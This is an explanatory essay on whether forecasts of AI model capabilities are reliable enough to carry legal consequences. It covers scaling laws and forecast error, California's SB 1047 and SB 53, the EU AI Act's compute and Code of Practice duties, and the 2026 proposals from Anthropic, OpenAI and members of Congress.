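# Are AI Capability Forecasts Accurate Enough to Carry Legal Consequences?

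## Capability forecasts and the legal duties that rest on them

A capability forecast is a developer's statement, before or during training, of what an AI model will be able to do. Developers make these forecasts for their own planning, because large training runs are expensive and they want some idea of what they will get for the money. Some of the duties that legislators have proposed for AI developers would also have to rest on forecasts, because those duties would apply before training starts, when there is no model to test.

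People disagree about how much the law can rely on AI capability forecasts. A wrong forecast does little harm if a company only has to report it on a form. A fine for a wrong forecast can do more harm, because it may punish a company that forecast as well as anyone could have.

### Training, testing and thresholds

Developers train large models in stages. The first and usually largest is pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to make it better at predicting text and other data. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, can add a lot to what the model can do. Users and other companies then connect the model to search engines, code and other software, so its abilities can keep growing after the developer has finished working on it.

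During pretraining, developers watch the loss, which is the model's average prediction error on data that they kept out of training. For a text model the usual formula is

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ

where n is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, e^L. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely continuations, and its loss is ln 8, or about 2.08.

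Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most language models it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Algorithms and data improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Researchers call compute adjusted for these improvements "effective compute." The main tool for forecasting is the scaling law, a fitted equation that relates loss or test scores to compute, data or model size.

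Downstream performance, meaning scores on tasks that people care about, matters more for law than loss, which is of very little use to a regulator. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. The evaluation organisation METR instead reports the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. All these results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and tuning that testers use to bring out the most a model can do, so a strong model looks harmless when elicitation is weak.

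A capability threshold is a defined level of capability at which extra safeguards or duties apply, such as the level at which a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A developer who wants to allow for error keeps a safety margin between the forecast or measured capability and the threshold, and can schedule checkpoints to test the model and revise the forecast. Emergent abilities make this difficult because they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so anyone who extrapolates from the smaller models misses them.

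### Why a duty before training needs a forecast

A regulator can test a finished model, but before training, any statement about the model's capabilities is a forecast, even if a statute calls it something else. The forecast has to rely on the compute, data and training method that the developer plans to use, and on the results of earlier or smaller models.

Some early duties don't require a capability forecast. A law could require every developer planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP to guard its weights against theft, and the only thing anyone would have to predict is the size of the run. A capability forecast is needed when the law treats developers differently according to what their models will be able to do, for example by exempting harmless models or stopping dangerous ones.

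The main reason not to wait for the finished model is that some harms can happen before release. A thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and a developer's own staff may use a model long before customers do. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, acted on this kind of reasoning in late 2026. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment (how well a model's aims match those its developers intend). The company was not responding to any incident, and the delay is hard to explain unless it had some expectation of what the next model would be like.

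### The objection about luck

Suppose two companies forecast with equal care, using the same published methods on comparable data, and both conclude that their next model will stay below a legal threshold for cyberattack skills. One company is right. The other is fined when its model crosses the threshold, either because the model has an ability that no smaller model had shown or because, four months after release, an outside programmer finds a way to double its score by linking it to other software.

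It is hard to see what purpose the fine serves, since the company had already taken all the care it could. The fine gives that company and others a reason to forecast high, to word forecasts too loosely to be proved wrong, or to do less of the testing that would reveal errors. The companies most exposed to the fine are those building the largest models, because they have the fewest precedents to learn from.

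A miss is a gap between the forecast and the measured capability larger than the stated tolerance. Irreducible error is the part of a miss that no competent forecaster could have avoided with the knowledge available at the time. The objection is that emergent abilities and gains after pretraining make irreducible error so large that penalties for misses mostly punish forecasters for bad luck.

A hypothetical example shows why the size of the irreducible error matters. Suppose a forecast of a test score counts as a miss when it is off by more than 10 points, and the irreducible error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A careful forecaster then misses about 32% of the time. A sloppy one, whose method biases every forecast 5 points too low, misses about 38% of the time, so both would be penalized almost equally often. If the standard deviation is 3 points instead, the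 careful forecaster misses about once in a thousand forecasts and the sloppy one about once in twenty. The objection is therefore an empirical claim, and a law that works badly for one kind of forecast may work well for another.

Anthropic has conceded part of the premise. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its own safety argument, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has written that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what exact form the risks would take and how best to test for them, so laws written in advance ran a high risk of being ineffective. Neither statement measures how often capabilities change suddenly, and both come from a company that the duties would bind.

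The objection also assumes that the law imposes penalties simply because a forecast was wrong. Whether any law does so depends on what the forecast is about and what follows from it.

### What a forecast can be about

Training compute is the easiest thing to forecast, because the developer decides it and has already booked the chips and fixed the size of the model. The forecast can still be wrong, for instance if a run goes well and the developer extends it, but the developer knows about that before anyone else does.

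A test score is harder to forecast than compute because the developer has to predict loss from compute, predict performance on particular tasks from loss, and then guess how much post-training and elicitation will add.

A model either crosses a capability threshold or it doesn't, so the effect of a forecasting error depends on how close the model's score is to the threshold. If the score is far below the threshold, a forecaster can be badly wrong about the score and still correctly predict that the model won't cross. Close to the threshold, an error of a point or two can make that prediction wrong. A more basic problem is that the test score may not measure the danger that the threshold describes.

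The date of a crossing depends on all of this and on the company's own schedule. Late chips or a management decision to wait six weeks will make a forecast of the date wrong, even if the developer understood the technology perfectly.

Developers can state any of these as a single value, a range or a probability. Probabilities are the most honest form but the hardest for a court to use. If a developer forecasts a 20% chance that a model will cross a threshold and it does, that result alone doesn't show the forecast was wrong. One can only check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur, and that takes many forecasts.

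### What can follow from one

The legal consequences run, roughly, from mild to severe:

- filing, where the developer sends its forecast to an authority or publishes it, and corrects it later if necessary;
- planning, where it has to work out in advance what it would do on reaching a threshold;
- extra safeguards, such as tighter security or more testing, when the forecast comes close to a threshold;
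- a bar on training until the developer or an authority is satisfied that the risk is acceptable;
- fines, liability for damage and, at the far end, criminal penalties.

The order is not strict. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-month bar could hurt a developer more than a modest fine. The public may gain little from a six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported modelling by his group, the AI Futures Project, in which putting off pretraining for that long while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the model somewhat understates the effect.

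What triggers the legal consequence also matters. A law can require a developer that predicts danger to prepare for it, or it can fine a developer whose forecast turns out wrong. The objection about luck applies mainly to the fine, because a developer that prepares for a danger that never arrives loses time and money but is not accused of wrongdoing.

### California's SB 1047

California came close to enacting a duty of this kind in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act that February. The 8 April version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with that many operations in 2024. A developer might therefore need to forecast a model's performance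 to find out whether the bill applied.

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required being able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included enabling a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million of damage. Under the bill, a capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model.

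This forecast was demanding because the developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety, which the bill did not quantify, and also had to allow for "posttraining modifications". The bill defined these as changes to a model's capabilities after training by any means, including more training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. An ability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts modified the model to demonstrate it. The definition had no end date, so on a literal reading, a developer had to predict what skilled outsiders would get the model to do with methods developed in later years.

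A developer could also make the determination if the new model would do worse than a reference model on all the relevant benchmarks and had no greater general capability. The reference model had to either fall outside the bill and manifestly lack hazardous capabilities, or already have a determination. This route was much easier because it required a comparison of expected test scores instead of a forecast of danger. But a company building the most capable model so far could not use it, and those were the models that worried the bill's supporters.

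A developer that made the determination had to certify its basis, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The bill deemed a developer that had made a good-faith error to be in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other duties. The 30 days ran from the end of training, even if the error was discovered later. On the bill's plain wording, a developer could therefore no longer use this provision if someone discovered a dangerous use of the model in the third month after training, although the developer had been required to foresee later modifications.

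Developers that could not make the determination, because they expected danger or did not know, could still train the model. They had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, write and follow a safety protocol, and test the model after training. If the tests went well, they could make the determination then. The bill prohibited training only where an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

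By 5 June the California Legislature's text had become milder. The positive safety determination was now a "limited duty exemption", and the wording on whether a developer had to determine if its model qualified had changed from "shall" in April to "may". The developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one, but under a new definition this did not require full or practical certainty. Coverage now depended on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, instead of on expected performance. If another company fine-tuned a model with more than 25% of the original training compute, the result no longer counted as a derivative of the original, so the first developer was no longer responsible for that kind of change. The bill kept the perjury provision, the 30-day cure and the allowance for post-training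 modifications.

Opponents, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, still objected. They argued that nobody can vouch for a model that does not yet exist, and that a developer cannot foresee what other people will do with its model, especially if it publishes the weights. They also warned that the bill could send developers to prison for failing to anticipate harm. Wiener replied in an open letter in the summer of 2024 that perjury requires a knowingly false statement, which would not include an honest prediction that turns out wrong.

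Wiener had the better argument on that point, and the bill's text supported another. From June at the latest, claiming the exemption was optional, so a developer who felt unable to predict hazardous capability could make no prediction and take on the safeguards instead. The critics had a stronger case on later modifications, because the bill required developers to foresee other people's future inventions and excused wrong predictions for only a month.

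An Assembly committee removed the exemption in summer 2024, and after that every covered developer owed the same duties, whatever capabilities it expected its model to have. In August, further amendments dropped the perjury provision and the Frontier Model Division and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The legislature passed the bill at the end of that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

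When Newsom vetoed the bill, it no longer included the determination before training, so the veto was not a judgment on that provision. He mainly objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when a smaller specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether people used a model in high-risk settings. His message also objected to a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which is close to a request for better forecasts.

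### SB 53 and the honest mistake

A year later Newsom signed a different bill by Wiener, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It does not require a safety determination before training. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set and assess capability thresholds, and a report when they release a new frontier model. The act covers developers who have started a training run and intend to use more than 10²⁶ operations, so a forecast of compute can bring a company under the act.

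The provision of SB 53 that matters most for forecasts forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts any statement that was made "in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so a sincere but careless forecast is not exempt. A developer whose careful, good-faith forecast proves wrong keeps the exemption without having to report the error within a month or switch anything off.

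A good-faith clause largely answers the complaint about luck, because a court would look at how the developer reached its forecast and what it knew at the time. But the clause does little about an honest, reasonable forecast that is too vague for anyone to act on. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate one, its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another for what they actually intend.

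### Estimates of dates in the EU Code of Practice

In the European Union, a duty to forecast is in force for providers that have accepted it. The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that providers can sign to show how they comply. Most of the large American developers signed at least its safety and security chapter, but Meta refused.

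Under that chapter, each signatory defines systemic risk tiers, which are a form of capability threshold, and writes a framework describing how it will deal with them. The framework also sets trigger points for extra evaluations, and the signatory has to allow a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), signatories also estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They may give these forecasts as time ranges or probability distributions, and may draw on aggregate forecasts produced with other providers. They have to justify the estimates, including the assumptions and uncertainties behind them.

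The wording favours reading this as a duty to justify a forecast rather than a duty to be right. "Reasonably foresee" is a standard for the forecaster's conduct, and the explicit permission to use ranges and distributions would make little sense if a signatory were in breach whenever its predicted date proved wrong. A recital to the chapter also treats information about future developments as subject to change. A signatory that expected to cross a tier in 2028, gave sensible reasons and crossed it in 2027 would have made an inaccurate forecast, but would not obviously be in breach. It would be in a much weaker position if it had given no reasons, or had kept repeating 2028 after its own tests showed otherwise.

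The AI Act likewise lets the Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent infringement, not for bad luck. The fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This leniency lets a signatory protect itself by giving a wide range. A range from 2027 to 2035 is easy to justify and nearly impossible to get wrong, but it is of little help to a regulator trying to decide when to have staff and tests ready. The measure does not require anyone to score the estimates afterwards, and its consequences are similar to those of filing and planning duties. Because it requires signatories to forecast a date, which is the hardest kind of forecast, it is quite sensible that the law demands the least certainty here.

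### Notification of training compute

The AI Act itself contains a simpler forecast. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and hence systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The duty can therefore arise before training ends, or before it begins. A recital justifies this on the grounds that training takes a lot of planning and providers allocate the compute up front, so they can know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold.

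The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prepared guidelines in July 2025 under which providers are expected to estimate their compute before the large pretraining run starts. Providers may choose their own method, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. With that margin, an estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP allows for a true figure of up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ threshold.

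The duty to forecast compute is the only one described here with a numerical tolerance, so an official can say what counts as a miss. The official can also reasonably ask for an explanation, because the provider controls how much compute it uses, invoices and logs record the amount, and luck plays only a small part. But a provider can forecast its compute to within a few per cent and still have little idea what the model will be able to do, such as whether it could help with a cyberattack.

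### The proposals of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI developers began asking for rules that would apply during training. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect.

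Eight days later, Amodei and the heads of OpenAI both published proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing. Under the first principle, as Lifland quotes it, companies would complete a risk assessment "each time they commence training or internal deployment" of a new frontier model. An assessment at the start of training can only describe the model the company expects to get, so this principle would create a duty to forecast, though Amodei does not use that word.

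Amodei proposes that the government be able to block a model's release, and also its internal training and deployment, where the risk to the public is unacceptable, subject to a well-defined administrative process. This goes further than Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for government power to block or deter deployment. To control the pace of development, he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap the compute that companies use. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests no values for them, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes.

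Amodei stays with ordinary tort law, the body of rules on compensation for harm, for penalties. In the passage that thezvi quotes, companies are responsible, according to fault, for harms they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". A company that made a careful but wrong forecast would have a defence under that standard, though complying with the new legislation would not by itself protect it. But if an agency bars training because it wrongly predicts that a model will be dangerous, the developer loses months however careful it has been.

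Lifland supports the power to block but expects it to be messy. He writes that contested judgement calls seem unavoidable given the current state of the science of risk assessment. He would rather cap the compute used for AI research, which is a quantity people can count. Thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk assessment report that a company would find hard to game, and he wants to know who would decide whether a report is good enough.

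OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman consider perplexity, which they call their closest approximation of a model's IQ, the most promising basis for these thresholds when used alongside other evaluations. They think the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what the model is doing.

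A developer can measure perplexity throughout pretraining and stop when the run reaches the limit, so that part of the rule could work with almost no forecasting. But perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, not what it can do once someone gives it tools. Companies would also have to agree on a common test text, since perplexity varies with the text and with how a model splits it into tokens. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

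Amodei's text is an outline, and OpenAI's discusses shared standards without giving government a specific role. Neither was a bill when it appeared. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, also mentions a draft bill by Anthropic that became known in October and would have overridden state laws. The November essay would instead leave states free to go further in most areas.

Congress already had bills of its own, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described in mid-September. The Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would require audits and assessments according to a company's revenue and resources. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for companies that do not comply. As WLRN describes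 it, the bill would not penalise a company for a mistaken prediction.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on developing superintelligence, and Casar renewed the call on the day Amodei's essay came out, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Their summary defines the banned systems by their capabilities, including matching or exceeding human cognitive performance. To comply, a company would have to know before it finished training a model whether the model would meet that definition. Of the proposals circulating in late 2026, the ban would demand the most from capability forecasts.

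## From training compute to test scores

To forecast the results of a large run, a developer first trains a series of small models with the same architecture, data mix and training settings, and records how the results improve as compute grows. It then fits a curve to those results and extends it to the compute it plans to use. This works well for loss and fairly well for an average over many tests, but it is much less reliable for any one test. That is a problem for regulators, because a capability threshold usually concerns one kind of task.

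### The loss law

The simplest scaling law for loss is

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

where C is the training compute in FLOP and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with it. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since no one can predict every next word of a text. Researchers call E the irreducible loss, but it is a property of the text and has nothing to do with irreducible error in a forecast. The rest, a·C^(−b), is the part of the loss that more compute can remove. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks.

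Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and first trains three small models with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, which reach losses of 2.700, 2.494 and 2.331. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.206 and the second by 0.163, or about 0.79 times as much. Under the scaling law, every tenfold increase multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(−b). The drops in loss shrink by the same factor, so 10^(−b) is about 0.79 and b is about 0.1. The next two drops should be about 0.13 and 0.10, which gives a forecast loss of about 2.10 for the large model. The full equation has E = 1.7 and a = 100. Real fits use more than three models because individual results are noisy.

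Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three public datasets. They used small runs to forecast the loss of two larger ones that needed about 300 times as much compute, and each forecast was off by 0.7%. One of the larger runs trained a fairly small model on a very large amount of text for its size, which developers often do because small models are cheaper to run.

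Most forecasts of loss are less accurate than that. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected results for 485 published models, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws and concluded that 4% is the best error a forecaster typically gets. This is partly because training starts from random weights, and changing only those starting weights can move the final loss by up to about 4%. Forecasters can't predict the direction of that change, so the error is irreducible.

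### From loss to a score

In the two-step method, the developer forecasts loss from compute and then converts the loss into a test score. The conversion usually follows an S-shaped curve, because scores stay near the level of guessing for a while, then climb, then flatten out near the top:

accuracy = g + h / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here g is the score from guessing, h is the most a model can gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at which it has gained half of that, and k sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls. For a test with four choices per question, g is 25% and h is 75 points. If k is 10 and L₀ is 2.1, the planned model, whose forecast loss is 2.10, would score about 63%. The three small models would score about 25%, 26% and 32%. Nobody could work out the shape of the curve from those three scores, so the developer needs some models that already score well above guessing.

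Small errors in loss become large errors in the forecast score where the curve is steep. In this example, a 0.7% error in the loss moves the forecast score by nearly 3 points. With a 4% error, the true score could be anywhere from about 48% to 78%.

Gadre and colleagues also needed larger models. Using a similar curve, they forecast their 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate on 17 tests from runs that took 20 times less compute, and were off by only 0.05%. But the fit included a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which raised the compute required to about ten times that for fitting the loss law. When they left that model out, the forecast was off by 10.64%.

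Loss is also an imperfect guide to scores. On a multiple-choice test, a model that gives the right answer a 30% probability gets the question right if the wrong answers have 25%, 25% and 20%, but wrong if one of them has 40%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identified this probability on wrong answers as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. The link between loss and scores is weaker still for difficult tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 models by their loss on ordinary web text and compared that ranking with their rankings on six hard tests, including olympiad mathematics and graduate-level science. The average correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

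The direct method skips loss and fits a curve from compute to accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed a simple version in December 2025:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. For multiple-choice tests, Q is first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. If a series of models answers 30% of questions correctly at 10²¹ FLOP and 45% at 10²², then −ln Q has fallen from 1.20 to 0.80, which is about 0.66 times its earlier value. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase in compute gives forecasts of 59% at 10²³ and 70% at 10²⁴.

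The Apple team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the curve on runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. It then forecast the scores of larger models on 12 public tests, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. In a separate comparison, the direct method was off by 1.5 points on average and two versions of the two-step method by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's larger errors to its second step, which amplifies any error from the first. They describe these figures as averages over all their benchmarks, but the direct method's 1.5 points matches its average over only five multiple-choice tests, so the comparison is probably weak evidence about mathematics or code. The forecasts were also a short extrapolation, since the largest models forecast had used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest in the fit.

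### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known forecasts that extrapolate across a large gap in training compute are a few years old. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two of them. In the first, made shortly after GPT-4's training run started, the company forecast the model's loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It fitted the loss law to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used no partial results from the run.

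The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and relied on models trained with at most a thousandth of the final model's compute. OpenAI fitted a curve much like the direct method's to the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. It registered the forecast before training finished, using only information from before the run, so in principle it could have filed the same forecast with a regulator before training began. OpenAI's published graphs show both forecasts very close to the results, but the company gave no figure for the error.

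OpenAI's coding forecast left out the 15 hardest problems on the test and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. OpenAI published the graph for the third-easiest group and reported that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest. The method only works for problems that every model in the series solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because scores of zero give no trend to extend. Dangerous capabilities may well resemble the 15 omitted problems, since regulators worry most about things that smaller models cannot do.

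OpenAI also reported results on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Earlier models got worse at it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extending that trend would have wrongly predicted a lower score.

### How error grows with distance

The further a forecaster extends a curve, the more an error in its slope matters. Let C₀ be the compute of the largest small model and R the removable part of the loss. Taking logarithms, the loss law becomes

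ln R(C) = ln R(C₀) − b · ln(C/C₀)

If the fitted exponent b is wrong by d, the forecast of ln R is wrong by d · ln(C/C₀), where C/C₀ is the compute ratio. With d = 0.01, the forecast of the removable loss R is off by about 2% at 10 times the compute, 5% at 100 times and 10% at 10,000 times.

The same rule applies to a test score that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. A forecaster who expects 17 points for each tenfold increase in compute, when the true gain is 15, will be 2 points too high after one such increase, 4 after two and 8 after four. This error grows slowly because each tenfold increase adds only another 2 points. Errors can be much larger if the slope changes along the way or if the forecaster estimated it from the wrong models.

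Choshen and colleagues give an example of the second problem. To save on training runs, they took the part of the scaling law that describes model size from earlier research on other models. For Meta's OPT models, their forecasts for the 175-billion-parameter version were off by 15% when they started from a 30-billion-parameter model, 25% from 13 billion and 37% from 8.7 billion. But when they used the same shortcut to forecast the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from 1-billion-parameter versions, they were off by less than 1%.

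The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the equation used. Developers often use the Chinchilla version of the loss law, which treats the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately and was meant for choosing the best balance between the two. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Chinchilla forecasts the loss of larger models poorly, and that its forecasts get worse as the gap in compute widens.

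The clearest estimate of how far test scores can be safely extrapolated comes from backtests, in which researchers hide a finished model's score and try to forecast it from models trained with less compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports backtests on Pythia, a family of openly available models in eight sizes. The models were tested on 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Both tests are generative, meaning the model writes out an answer instead of picking one from a list.

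On the school problems, forecasts from compute became useful once the largest model in the fit had used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. If the gap was wider, the error rose and the fitted constants were unreliable. If it was narrow enough, the error for a single attempt per problem levelled off at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a model that really solves 10% of the problems, the forecast would then be between about 8% and 13%. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted a problem as solved if any of 10,000 attempts succeeded, they needed a model that had used about a thirtieth of the target's compute. On the competition problems, some of the fitted constants held steady over a thousandfold range of compute and others over only a tenfold range.

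OpenAI's coding forecast covered three orders of magnitude of compute. The results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI chose problems that its small models could already solve, and Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that selecting or grouping problems may improve forecasts. To forecast a planned run of 10²⁶ FLOP across a gap of two orders of magnitude, a developer would first have to train a model with the same recipe and 10²⁴ FLOP. That would add about 1% to the compute, which seems reasonable to require by law.

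### Forecasts made during a run

A developer that has already started training can also use data from the run itself to forecast scores. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of 144 earlier training runs and used it to forecast how a new model's scores would develop. Across 66 tests, its forecasts missed by an average of 1.99 percentage points (the mean absolute error). Logistic laws, which are S-shaped curves like the one above, missed by an average of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the model's true later loss. In real use, developers would have to forecast that loss too, so the logistic laws would probably do worse.

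The network also predicts a range that should contain the true score 80% of the time. In the tests, the range did so 77.6% of the time, which is good calibration. A regulator could do more with such a range than with a single number.

But the network makes its forecast only after seeing the scores from the first 20% of the run, so the forecast could support a duty that applies at a checkpoint but not one that applies before training. The same limit applies to *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), in which language models such as Claude Opus 5 forecast a run's final loss from its early part. One of the paper's example answers lists its assumptions, including that nobody restarts the run or changes the data mix before it ends. A developer could easily do either, so a forecast filed with a regulator should list its assumptions too.

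### Averages and single tests

Researchers usually report accuracy as an average over many tests. An average can look excellent even when the forecast for one test is badly wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a developer forecasts 17 scores and is 1.5 points too high on 16 of them and 24 points too low on the last, which measures help with cyberattacks. The forecast of the average is exactly right, but a regulator who wanted to know only about cyberattacks would be relying on a forecast that is 24 points too low.

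Gadre and colleagues found this pattern in their forecasts for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The table shows how far the forecast missed on each test, as a percentage of the model's true error rate.

| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
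| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a short description. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, a forecast with a relative error of 82% would have put that figure at about 5% or about 55%. The training datasets are all large collections of mostly web text, yet the forecast error on OpenBookQA ranges from 2% to 17% across them, so a developer cannot assume that a test forecast well for one dataset will be forecast well for another.

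A mean absolute error is a fairer summary, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel, but it can still hide a large error on a single test. An average of 1.99 points over 66 tests could come from errors of 1.5 points on 65 of them and nearly 34 points on the other. Hu and colleagues report a much smaller spread. Among the individual tests they list, the network's average error ranges from 0.5 points on HellaSwag to 5.3 on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

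The direct method is also more accurate on some tests than on others. Krajewski and colleagues were off by 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on GSM8K. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 5.6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7. A developer's forecasts would then fall outside a 10-point tolerance about 15% of the time on GSM8K and almost never on the science questions. A single tolerance for all tests would therefore be far stricter for some capabilities than for others, so a fair regulator would have to set one for each test, based on past errors on that test.

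The good results also come partly from selecting the tests. Gadre and colleagues forecast an average over 17 tests, including only those on which at least one small model, with about 154 million parameters, had already scored 10 points above guessing. Krajewski and colleagues likewise fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. Such rules make sense for testing whether a trend continues, but a legislator cannot leave a capability out of a law because small models show no sign of it. Lourie and colleagues (2025) looked at a wider range of tasks and found that only 39% of downstream scaling trends were predictable.

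### New recipes and dangerous tasks

Apart from OpenAI's, nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones laws are aimed at. The largest runs that Gadre, Krajewski, Schaeffer and their colleagues forecast used between about 6 × 10²¹ and 4 × 10²² FLOP, hundreds of times less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The curves may well hold at larger scales, and developers surely have private evidence about this that outsiders can't check.

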